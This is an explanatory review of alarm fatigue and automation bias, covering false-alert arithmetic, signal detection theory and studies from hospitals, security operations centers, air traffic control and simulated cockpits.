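# Alarm Fatigue and Automation Bias in Human Review of Automated Alerts

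## How automated alerts reach a human reviewer, and why most are false

Hospitals, armies, airports and computer security teams use automated detectors to watch for rare dangers, such as a failing heart, a nerve agent in the air or an intruder on a network. The detector usually passes an alert, or alarm, to a person (the reviewer), who decides whether the danger is real and what to do about it. Two well-known problems can make that decision worse. Alarm fatigue is a weaker, slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. Both problems arise in settings where real threats are so rare that even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts.

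### From sensor to report

Suppose an employee's account copies several thousand files to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning. Software on the file server records each transfer. An intrusion detection system, a program that searches such records for signs of a break-in, converts them into a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, nobody is told about the copying. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two methods of detection. Signature detection searches for patterns that someone has already defined as hostile. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for the user or machine, so it can catch a new kind of attack, but it can also flag an employee whose habits are merely unusual.

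In a large organization, the alert joins a queue at the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors the organization's computer systems. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division of labor in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Software may first filter, rank and group the alerts. A "Tier 1" analyst then performs triage, deciding which alerts to dismiss and which to investigate or escalate. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats. Finally, someone either closes the case or reports an attack. If they report an attack but the employee was only backing up work before a holiday, they have made a false threat report, which is a person's report of an attack or danger that did not occur.

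A chemical alarm or a bedside monitor follows the same sequence with a shorter queue. In every case, a person chose the threshold. Lowering it catches more real threats but also flags more harmless events. The reviewer mostly sees events that crossed the threshold, which are a mix of the real threats the detector caught and the harmless events that most resembled threats.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

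Each event is either a real threat or harmless, and the detector either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The letter in each cell stands for the number of events with that outcome.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat** | Hit, or true positive (H) | Miss, or false negative (M) |
| **Harmless event** | False alarm, or false positive (F) | Correct rejection, or true negative (C) |

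The same table describes the reviewer, with "reports a threat" and "dismisses the alert" as the column headings. The common measures are all ratios of these cells:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all monitored events that are real threats | (H + M) / (H + M + F + C) |
| Sensitivity | Share of real threats that the detector flags | H / (H + M) |
| Specificity | Share of harmless events that the detector leaves alone | C / (F + C) |
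| False-positive rate | Share of harmless events that the detector flags | F / (F + C) |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are true | H / (H + F) |
| False-alarm share | Share of alerts that are false | F / (H + F) |

Specificity and the false-positive rate add up to one, as do precision and the false-alarm share. The table omits accuracy, the share of all events that the detector classifies correctly, because accuracy is nearly useless for rare threats. For example, CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page on forecast verification from an Australian weather research center, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado for Finley's 1884 forecasts. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

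The phrase "false alarm rate" has two common meanings, and Finley's table shows how much they can differ. He wrongly forecast a tornado on 72 of the 2,752 occasions when none came, a false-positive rate of 2.6%. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were wrong, a false-alarm share of 72%. Meteorologists try to call the first figure the "false alarm rate" and the second the "false alarm ratio", but Barnes and colleagues, in a *Corrigendum* (2009) to their own earlier paper, found that 10 of 26 articles in their field used the terms inconsistently.

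Computer security uses the term "false alarm rate" even less consistently. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) collected definitions from published work on intrusion detection. Some papers used the term for the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, some for the share of alarms that are false, and some for the share of real attacks missed. Others added or averaged the false-positive and miss rates. Axelsson defines the term as the false-positive rate, but elsewhere uses a false alarm rate of 50% to mean that half of the alarms are false. Even the false-positive rate can have different denominators. Ndichu and colleagues define one for the analyst as a share of the harmless alerts in the queue, which are far fewer than the harmless events on the network. A reader therefore can't interpret a false alarm rate of 5% without knowing its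 denominator.

### Bayes' theorem and the base rate

A reviewer deciding whether an alert is real needs to know the precision, which is the share of alerts that are real. Precision depends on the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and also on the base rate.

Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, and let N events occur. Of these, b × N are real threats, and the detector flags a share s of them, which gives b × s × N true alerts. The other (1 − b) × N events are harmless, and the detector flags a share f of those. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels:

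precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning a conditional probability around: from the probability of an alert given a threat to the probability of a threat given an alert. The same result is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that an alert is real = b / (1 − b) × s / f

The term s / f is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alert raises the odds of a threat. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A positive result raises the odds of illness 99-fold, from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 101, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who hear the question for the first time tend to guess far higher because of the base-rate fallacy, in which they focus on the 99% and forget how rare the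 disease is.

Axelsson's paper applies the arithmetic to an imaginary computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who has other duties. The installation produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. He then works out how low the false-positive rate would have to be for the officer to take the alarms seriously. With perfect sensitivity and one false positive per 100,000 harmless events, two alarms in three are real. At a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, 58% of alarms are still real. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect sensitivity. The formula implies a rough rule that the false-positive rate must be about as small as the base rate for half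 of the alerts to be true.

Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited much more by how well it avoids false alarms on harmless activity than by how well it recognizes attacks. In published tests, several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real in his installation. The best systems came close to the requirement, though he left open whether they would do so outside the test. He also assumed that an officer would tolerate at most half of all alarms being false, and thought even that generous. Studies of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators would have lost trust in the device by that point, but nobody had tested this in computer security.

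Axelsson says his inputs are assumptions, and his use of individual records as the unit deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. An intrusion that touches ten records gives the detector ten chances to catch it, and one alert may be enough. If each record had an independent 30% chance of triggering an alert, the detector would still catch 97% of such intrusions, so its owner could set a much stricter threshold. The real gain would be smaller because records from the same attack tend to resemble one another, and there would be no gain for an attack that leaves only one record.

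Axelsson's argument still largely holds. He expected the base rate to fall as faster computers produced more records without a matching rise in attacks. According to Erbacher, anomaly detectors had cut their false positives by at best a factor of ten in the two decades since, while the volume of data had grown by far more. Erbacher took one organization's inbound traffic from 2011, 2.5 terabytes a day, and applied a false-positive rate of 0.37% of packets, which is good by published standards. That would produce about 443,000 false alerts an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, a single shift would need about 37,000 analysts. No SOC works packet by packet, and Erbacher acknowledges that counting whole sessions would soften the result, so the estimate is best read as a warning that published false-positive rates can look small and still produce too many false alerts to review. Field data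 also suggest that most alerts are false. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of warnings will precede one, even from a sensitive system with a low false-positive rate.

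### One day's alerts, with a reviewer added

At Axelsson's base rate, 20 of a day's 1,000,000 events are malicious. A detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 19.8 of them on average, along with about 10,000 of the 999,980 harmless events. About 0.2% of the roughly 10,020 alerts would be true.

Testing this detector beforehand might not have revealed the problem, because test sets often contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Erbacher mentions one in which attacks made up 40% of the data. On such a set, the same detector, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, would have a precision of 98.5%.

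A reviewer who examines every alert, recognizes 90% of the real attacks and correctly dismisses 95% of the harmless events is careful by most standards. In this example, the reviewer dismisses about 9,500 false alerts and reports the rest.

| Stage | Real attacks | Harmless events | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events on the network | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Alerts from the detector | 19.8 | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
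| Reports from the reviewer | 17.8 | about 500 | 3.4% |

The reviewer passes on about 18 real attacks and 500 false alarms. The odds that an event is a real attack start at 1 to 49,999. The detector multiplies those odds by 99, raising them to 1 to 505. The reviewer's likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, which raises them to about 1 to 28. Although both stages work well, 28 of every 29 reports are still false. For half of the reports to be true, the reviewer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.18%, wrongly passing on 18 of every 10,000 harmless alerts instead of 500.

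Adding a reviewer makes the reports far more trustworthy, but the reviewer also accounts for most of the missed attacks. Of the 2.2 attacks that go unreported, the detector misses 0.2 and the reviewer misses 2.

The example makes the arrangement look better than it is in at least two ways. It treats the reviewer's errors as unrelated to the detector's, but the detector selected the 10,000 harmless events that looked most like attacks, and these may well fool a person for the same reasons. It also assumes that the reviewer gives alert number 10,000 the same attention as the first. At Erbacher's 12 alerts an hour, the day's queue would take 835 hours, or more than a hundred eight-hour shifts, so real teams skip, skim or suppress alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly because so many are false,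 but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more attacks. If the detector ran at 70% sensitivity with one false positive per 100,000 events, it would raise 24 alerts a day, 14 of them real. The same reviewer would then report about 13 attacks a day and make a false report only every other day, but the organization would miss about five more real attacks a day. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does, which Bayes' theorem cannot determine.

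### Signal detection theory and the best criterion

Signal detection theory takes the consequences of errors into account. It grew out of work on radar and noisy communication channels, and psychologists have used it since the 1950s to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of walking on a foggy night, when you hear what may be footsteps and see what may be an outline. The theory treats all of this evidence as one number, which is higher on average when somebody is there than when nobody is, but varies from one occasion to the next. In the standard version, the number follows a bell curve in each case, and the two curves have equal width and overlap. You say "yes" when the number exceeds some cut-off.

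Two quantities then determine how often the observer is right. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the observer can tell a threat from a harmless event. It is the distance between the centers of the two curves divided by their common standard deviation. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "threat". Moving the criterion trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse, without changing d′. The number of misses alone is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's skill. A reviewer who misses many attacks may be unable to recognize them, or may recognize them fairly well but require a lot of evidence before reporting one.

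Discriminability (d′) is seldom 3 or higher. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) lists published values: 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.6 for experts screening for cervical cancer and 1.5 to 2.7 for polygraphs. With the cut-off midway between the curves, the false-positive and false-negative rates are each about 30% at a d′ of 1 and about 15% at a d′ of 2. Reducing both to 1% requires a d′ above 4.5. The detector in the worked example, which has 1% error rates, is therefore better than almost any diagnostic test in use, but 99.8% of its alerts are still false.

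The best place for the criterion depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two errors. The theory expresses it as a likelihood ratio, β: how many times more probable the evidence must be under "threat" than under "harmless" before the observer should say "threat". In the form that Scurich and colleagues use,

best β = (probability of harmless / probability of threat) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

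Landy derives a more general version of the formula from the payoffs of all four outcomes, in which each cost is the difference between being right and being wrong about that kind of event. Rarer threats raise β, which means demanding stronger evidence, while more harmful misses lower it. In the aviation study, a "positive" is a passenger selected as low-risk, so a false positive is the dangerous error, and anyone reusing the formula needs to check the labels first.

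The reviewer in the worked example has a d′ of about 2.9 and, on the equal-width model, a β of about 1.7. The queue contains 505 false alerts for each true one. According to the formula, the reviewer's criterion is therefore optimal if missing an attack is about 300 times as bad as filing a false report. If the two errors were equally bad, β should be 505. A reviewer with the same skill would then report about five of the day's real attacks and file two false reports, instead of 18 and 500. Neither result shows incompetence, since the difference comes from how the reviewer weighs the two errors. Scurich and colleagues are right that the acceptable tradeoff is a value judgment, which data about the detector can't settle.

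The fact that most reports are false is therefore not in itself evidence of bad reviewing. Under Landy's version of the rule, a reviewer should report a threat whenever the odds of one, given all the evidence, are at least as high as the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is a thousand times worse, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is worth reporting. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who have reason to use a strict criterion because bombs are extremely rare, but also reason to use a lenient one because missing a bomb is a catastrophe. He adds that people appear to be poor at finding the best criterion when the base rate is far from even.

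The formula counts a fixed loss for each false alarm, such as the time spent on a search, and assumes that false alarms do not change how the observer responds to later ones. If they weaken that response, each does more harm than the time lost on its own search, and the threshold calculated from the formula is too low in practice.

### Too little trust and too much

In the worked example, a reviewer who assumed that every alert was false would be right 99.8% of the time, and one who assumed that all was well whenever the detector raised no alert would be wrong about once in five million events. Reviewers who work with such a detector every day therefore learn to discount its alerts and to assume that all is well when there are none.

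Seen this way, alarm fatigue is easy to understand, but automation bias is more puzzling, at least when people accept a wrong alert that other evidence contradicts. Alarm fatigue means trusting the machine too little and automation bias means trusting it too much, so someone who has dismissed thousands of false alerts should be very unlikely to believe one against the evidence. Part of the explanation may be that trust in a detector has two parts. Researchers use "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" for assuming that all is well when it is silent, and a reviewer can lose the habit of compliance while reliance stays intact. That would explain why someone ignores alarms and also fails to look for trouble between them, but not why a reviewer complies too readily and reports an attack because the machine raised an alert.

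## Alarm fatigue: how frequent false alarms weaken the response

According to most accounts of alarm fatigue, people who hear many unhelpful alarms become "desensitized" and then neglect even the few that matter. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety primer from a US government agency, gives the example of a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic. The overdose happened largely because colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered the drug to ignore the computer's alerts.

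"Desensitized" is a vague term for how frequent false alarms weaken the response, the step that most needs explaining. People may have learned to distrust the alarm, or they may have more alarms than they can answer.

### Distrust and overload

People may fail to respond to an alarm because they have noticed that it is usually wrong and give it less weight, or because they trust every alarm but lack the time or attention to deal with them all. Distrust and overload look the same from outside, but distrust should grow with the share of alarms that are false and persist on a quiet day. Overload should grow with the number of alarms and the amount of other work, even if every alarm is true, and ease as soon as the work does. The two are hard to tell apart in studies outside the laboratory because a detector with a high false-positive rate produces both a large number of alarms and a large share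 of false ones.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied distrust with almost no overload involved in his 1984 book *Cry-Wolf*. He warned volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, canceled the shock, and later warned them again. The second warning produced less fear than the first. One canceled warning can hardly overload anyone, so the weaker reaction must have come from what the volunteers had learned about the warning.

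*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) tested how the precision of warnings affects how quickly people respond. According to a summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of warnings were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were. Many detectors in use have a precision below 25%.

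The case for overload rests more on how much work alarms create. One review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, reports that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time. A nurse with that workload could fall behind during a busy hour, whatever they thought of the monitor's accuracy.

### Probability matching

People who distrust an alarm rarely ignore it altogether. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit known as probability matching. The other 10% followed an all-or-none strategy. Bliss (1993) reports in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind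 the paper, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

Matching works badly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 100 alarms sound and 25 are real. A person who matches responds to 25 of them, but if they choose at random, on average only a quarter of those, or about six, will be real.

| Strategy | Real threats caught | Real threats missed | Needless responses | Correct decisions |
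|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Answer 25 at random | about 6 | about 19 | about 19 | about 62 |
| Answer none | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

The best strategy depends on how bad a miss is. Suppose a needless response does 1 unit of harm and a missed threat does k units. Answering every alarm then does 75 units of harm, answering none does 25k, and random matching does 18.75 + 18.75k. The person should answer every alarm if k is above 3 and none if it is below 3. At exactly 3, all three strategies do 75 units of harm. Random matching never does less harm than the better of the other two strategies. This no longer holds if the person has some idea which alarms are real, because the 25 alarms they choose will then include more than six real ones.

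Probability matching may also be less common than Bliss and colleagues found. Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant, where they solved arithmetic problems while an alarm flagged faulty products. The share of alarms that were true was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group, and nobody could check an alarm before responding. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, average response rates rose with the share of true alarms much as matching would predict, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Even those who answered some tended to answer more than matching would predict. When half of the alarms were true, for example, they answered about two-thirds.

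The students lost as many points for missing a true alarm as for responding to a false one, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy whenever fewer than half were true. It also left more time for the arithmetic. The extreme cry-wolf effect in students who did this was therefore a reasonable response to the scoring rules.

### What changes when people can check

Most reviewers can check an alarm against other information, as when a nurse looks at the patient or a security analyst reads the log. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check the underlying data before responding. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't work on anything else. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, students checked most of them and made the correct decision 98% of the time. But checking left them less time for the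 arithmetic problems they also had to solve. In the three groups whose alarms had the lowest precision, students completed about 61 problems on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

The students seemed to mind missing a real problem more than responding needlessly. When 90% of alarms were true, many responded without checking and accepted a 10% risk of a needless response. When only 10% were true, ignoring an alarm carried the same risk of a miss, but the students nearly always checked, even though the points were the same in both cases. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly obeying a machine than for wrongly ignoring it. The story about a chemical plant may also have made a miss seem worse than the points implied.

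In a third experiment, the researchers made checking harder, so that a full check took about 14 seconds, but the students checked only slightly less. Adding another task in the fourth experiment had a larger effect. Of the 12 students for whom 10% of alarms were true, three ignored more than 90% of their alarms, although they could still check them. When 30% of alarms were true, students still checked most alarms.

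When people could check, the cry-wolf effect came back only when very low precision was combined with heavy workload. This suggests that distrust and overload work together: overloaded people have to drop something, and distrust makes an alarm the obvious choice. The experiments can't show how long this takes to develop in a job, because each block of 100 decisions lasted only about 13 minutes and the students hadn't already been through months of false alarms.

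### Compliance and reliance

Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, and argued that each depends on a different kind of detector error. False alarms should weaken compliance. People then respond slowly or not at all when the alarm sounds, and miss threats the detector caught. Missed detections should weaken reliance, so that people start checking during silence. Checking catches some threats the detector missed, but it takes time from other work and may lead people to intervene when nothing is wrong.

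Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms weakened both compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). This challenged the view that the two are independent. One plausible reason is that people form a single opinion of the machine, and a device that often gives false alarms seems generally broken. Its users would then ignore its alarms and also keep checking when it was silent.

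Manzey and colleagues' results fit Meyer's view better. In their first experiment, all the students in the groups with 90%, 70% and 50% false alarms almost never intervened when the detector was silent. Some students stopped trusting silence, but only when it became unreliable. In the group where it was wrong more than half the time, two students treated nearly every silent trial as an alarm.

This is weaker evidence against Dixon and colleagues than it looks. The experimenters changed precision by changing the base rate, so in the groups with the most false alarms, silence was also most likely to mean that nothing was wrong. Because silence was so rarely misleading, any tendency for false alarms to weaken reliance could have gone unnoticed. Manzey and colleagues say they did not design the experiments to detect such an effect.

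Reliance may be easier to damage than compliance, at least when people can check. In the second experiment, students almost never checked during the detector's silence when that silence was right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of the time when it was right 93% of the time. With the extra task in the fourth experiment, the checking rate at 93% accuracy dropped to about 9%. The busier students relied on the detector more because checking was harder to fit in, not because they knew more about it.

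### Alarm counts and response times in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every bedside-monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at one university hospital for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Including silent messages would make the daily figure almost seven times higher, but PSNet's primer quotes 187 next to the total of more than two million as if one followed from the other.

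At this rate, a nurse looking after two beds for 12 hours would hear about 187 alarms from those beds alone, or one every four minutes. If each took a minute to deal with, they would fill about a quarter of the shift.

Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm, using all the stored signals, and found that 88.8% were false. The monitor sometimes misclassified movement as a dangerous rhythm or missed heartbeats that were clearly visible in a signal from another electrode. Even true alarms were often for episodes that needed no treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

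The share of alarms that are actionable, meaning that they deserve attention or treatment, matters more to a nurse than the share that are true. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covers 24 observational studies of hospital monitors. The actionable share ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and from 3% to 13% in intensive care for children. It was 1% on the one children's ward studied. Some of this variation probably comes from the methods, since a single person often decided which alarms were actionable.

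These counts establish that nurses hear many unhelpful alarms, but they don't measure whether nurses respond worse as a result. Far fewer studies have tested that. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators took the fact that the nurses didn't remember the alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue, but distrust, overload or plain noise could explain it about equally well.

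Paine and colleagues found only two studies that compared nurses' exposure to alarms with their response times. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took 57.6 seconds on average to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest and 42.3 seconds for those in between. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference, which favors overload over distrust as the explanation for the slower responses. But the study covered only 710 alarms, and the difference in response time only just reached statistical significance.

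Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and examined 5,070 alarms over 210 hours of patient monitoring. Response times rose step by step with the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, both in intensive care and on an ordinary ward. This is the clearest hospital evidence that unhelpful alarms slow the response, but it does not establish why. Twenty such alarms in two hours could slow a nurse by making the next one less believable, by taking up time, or both. Alarm levels were not assigned at random, so the patients with the most alarms may have differed in other ways that affected how quickly a nurse came.

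Doctors who prescribe drugs by computer face a similar problem with warnings about doses, allergies and interactions. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) summarize two studies of how doctors respond to these alerts, including one by Ancker and colleagues (2017) on workload, work complexity and repeated alerts. According to their summary, the number of alerts had an inconsistent and nonlinear relationship with the share that doctors accepted. Response times in the study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues did not rise steadily with exposure either, and nurses responded fastest to patients with intermediate exposure. If alarm fatigue is real, it may set in only beyond some level of exposure, in which case an average effect per alarm would be misleading.

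### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also work with frequent false alerts, but one study found no cry-wolf effect among them. Their software raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 495 alerts, of which 45% were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58% across control centers, so the researchers could test whether controllers at centers with more false alerts responded worse to true ones.

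Those centers had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference version of the study covering 497 alerts at five facilities, also found that aircraft did not come too close to each other any more often where false alerts were more common.

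Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the radar for conflicts, and the alert backed up their own judgment. This fits the laboratory finding that the cry-wolf effect nearly vanishes when people can check the alarms themselves. The exceptions, which also fit the finding, were conflicts that were hard to picture from the flight paths. Controllers were least able to judge these cases themselves, and they relied more on the system's silence but complied less with its alerts.

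The study is good evidence that a false-alarm share near one half need not harm skilled people who have an independent view of the situation. However, five centers are a small sample for comparing error rates, particularly when controllers so rarely ignore true alerts. The study also provides little evidence about detectors with a higher share of false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them to be false, so controllers there had hardly any true alerts to remind them why the system existed.

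### When ignoring an alert is the right decision

About 11% of the heart-rhythm alarms in Drew and colleagues' sample were true, or odds of about 1 to 8. At those odds, a nurse with no other information should respond if missing a true alarm would be more than eight times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the bed, as it obviously would be for a possible cardiac arrest. But a glance at the screen can change the odds a great deal, and a nurse who sees a normal pulse on another channel may be right not to go.

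In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied how nurses decide whether to respond to an alarm. They filmed the rooms of ten newborns in intensive care for about 2,400 hours, during which the monitors and ventilators produced nearly 6,000 critical alarms. When no nurse was already in the room, one came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. This low rate is not clear evidence of severe alarm fatigue, because the nurses received every critical alarm on a handheld device, and most said in a questionnaire that they looked at it immediately and used other information, such as the infant's history, to decide whether to go. They also did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle.

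The nurses also responded selectively. The odds of a response were about 1.5 times as high for a slow heart rate as for low oxygen, and they rose with the length of the alarm. Nurses came faster for unstable infants and more slowly for the chronically ill. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, and many ended before anyone could have reached the room. The researchers recorded whether someone entered the room but did not judge whether someone should have, so these patterns don't prove that the nurses were right. Tired nurses could also be selective, but nurses who had stopped paying attention to alarms would be unlikely to respond this way.

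The usual statistics, such as override rates, don't show whether a reviewer is applying a strict but sensible response criterion or no longer looking at the evidence. Suppose a doctor sees 100 prescribing alerts, of which ten are relevant. A doctor who judges every alert correctly accepts those ten and overrides the other 90, for an override rate of 90%. A doctor who accepts ten at random has the same override rate but catches, on average, only one of the relevant alerts.

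PSNet's primer cites high override rates as evidence that alert fatigue is common, but it also says clinicians should ignore most alerts because most are inconsequential. High override rates may therefore reflect sound judgment rather than fatigue. The primer's stronger evidence is that doctors override even "critical" warnings of severe harm, although a warning that the software labels critical may still be wrong for a particular patient.

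The confusion extends well beyond one primer. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors and found only one that gave a way to determine whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which measures the supposed cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Twelve of the 22 reported how many alerts there were and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. In *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues (2023) instead gave 400 Polish nurses a questionnaire. A questionnaire can record how burdened nurses feel, but nurses who miss alarms may not know that they do.

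Ray and colleagues' study of medication alerts shows why the definition matters. Doctors inappropriately overrode warnings about drug interactions more often than other types, yet these were not the alerts they overrode most often overall. General fatigue should have produced similar override rates for every type of alert. The doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, perhaps because the warnings were badly designed. If so, cutting interaction warnings would do little good and might remove some that mattered, but explaining the severity more clearly could help.

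Their proposed measure is a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. This would improve on override rates because it would not count a doctor's dismissal of useless alerts as a failure. Ray and colleagues stress that nobody has yet validated it. It also requires experts to judge which responses were appropriate, and a baseline from before the fatigue set in. A nurse who learned to ignore the monitors in the first week of the job, or a doctor whose colleagues gave the same advice as in the teenager's case, might show no decline.

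## Automation bias: how reviewers accept a wrong alert or a wrong silence

Doctors override most of the alerts they see while prescribing, but they also accept some computer output that is wrong. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%. In another study it cites, wrong alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

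Accepting the mistaken diagnosis is a commission error because the clinician acts on a wrong signal despite contrary evidence, here the heart tracing itself. A clinician who missed the condition because the software failed to flag it would have made an omission error. The American psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both errors with colleagues in simulated cockpits in the 1990s.

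### Missed events and wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates, half of whom had an automated aid. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving circle centered while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid announced most of these events in an on-screen message and recommended a response.

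The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students could have avoided both kinds of error by checking the gauges and map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students followed wrong instructions 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Only one student never followed any, and 23% followed all six. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% as the accuracy of these students on unannounced events, but the average of 2.44 misses implies 59%. The 65% looks like the commission rate in the wrong place.)

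The aid still improved performance overall, because it was right about the other 88 events. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The figures for wrong instructions were calculated by subtraction from Skitka's other averages.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
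| Aid gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about six. The aid failed on 12% of events. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gains and losses would have balanced at a failure rate of about 20%. This comparison counts every mistake equally, but in an aircraft, a few new errors on rare and dangerous events could easily outweigh a larger number of small improvements.

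The scoring exaggerates how alert the unaided students were, because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event, even the wrong button, as noticing it. This may partly explain why these students did so much better on the six unannounced events than on the ordinary ones. But the researchers scored both groups this way, so the lenient scoring can't explain the difference between 3% and 41%.

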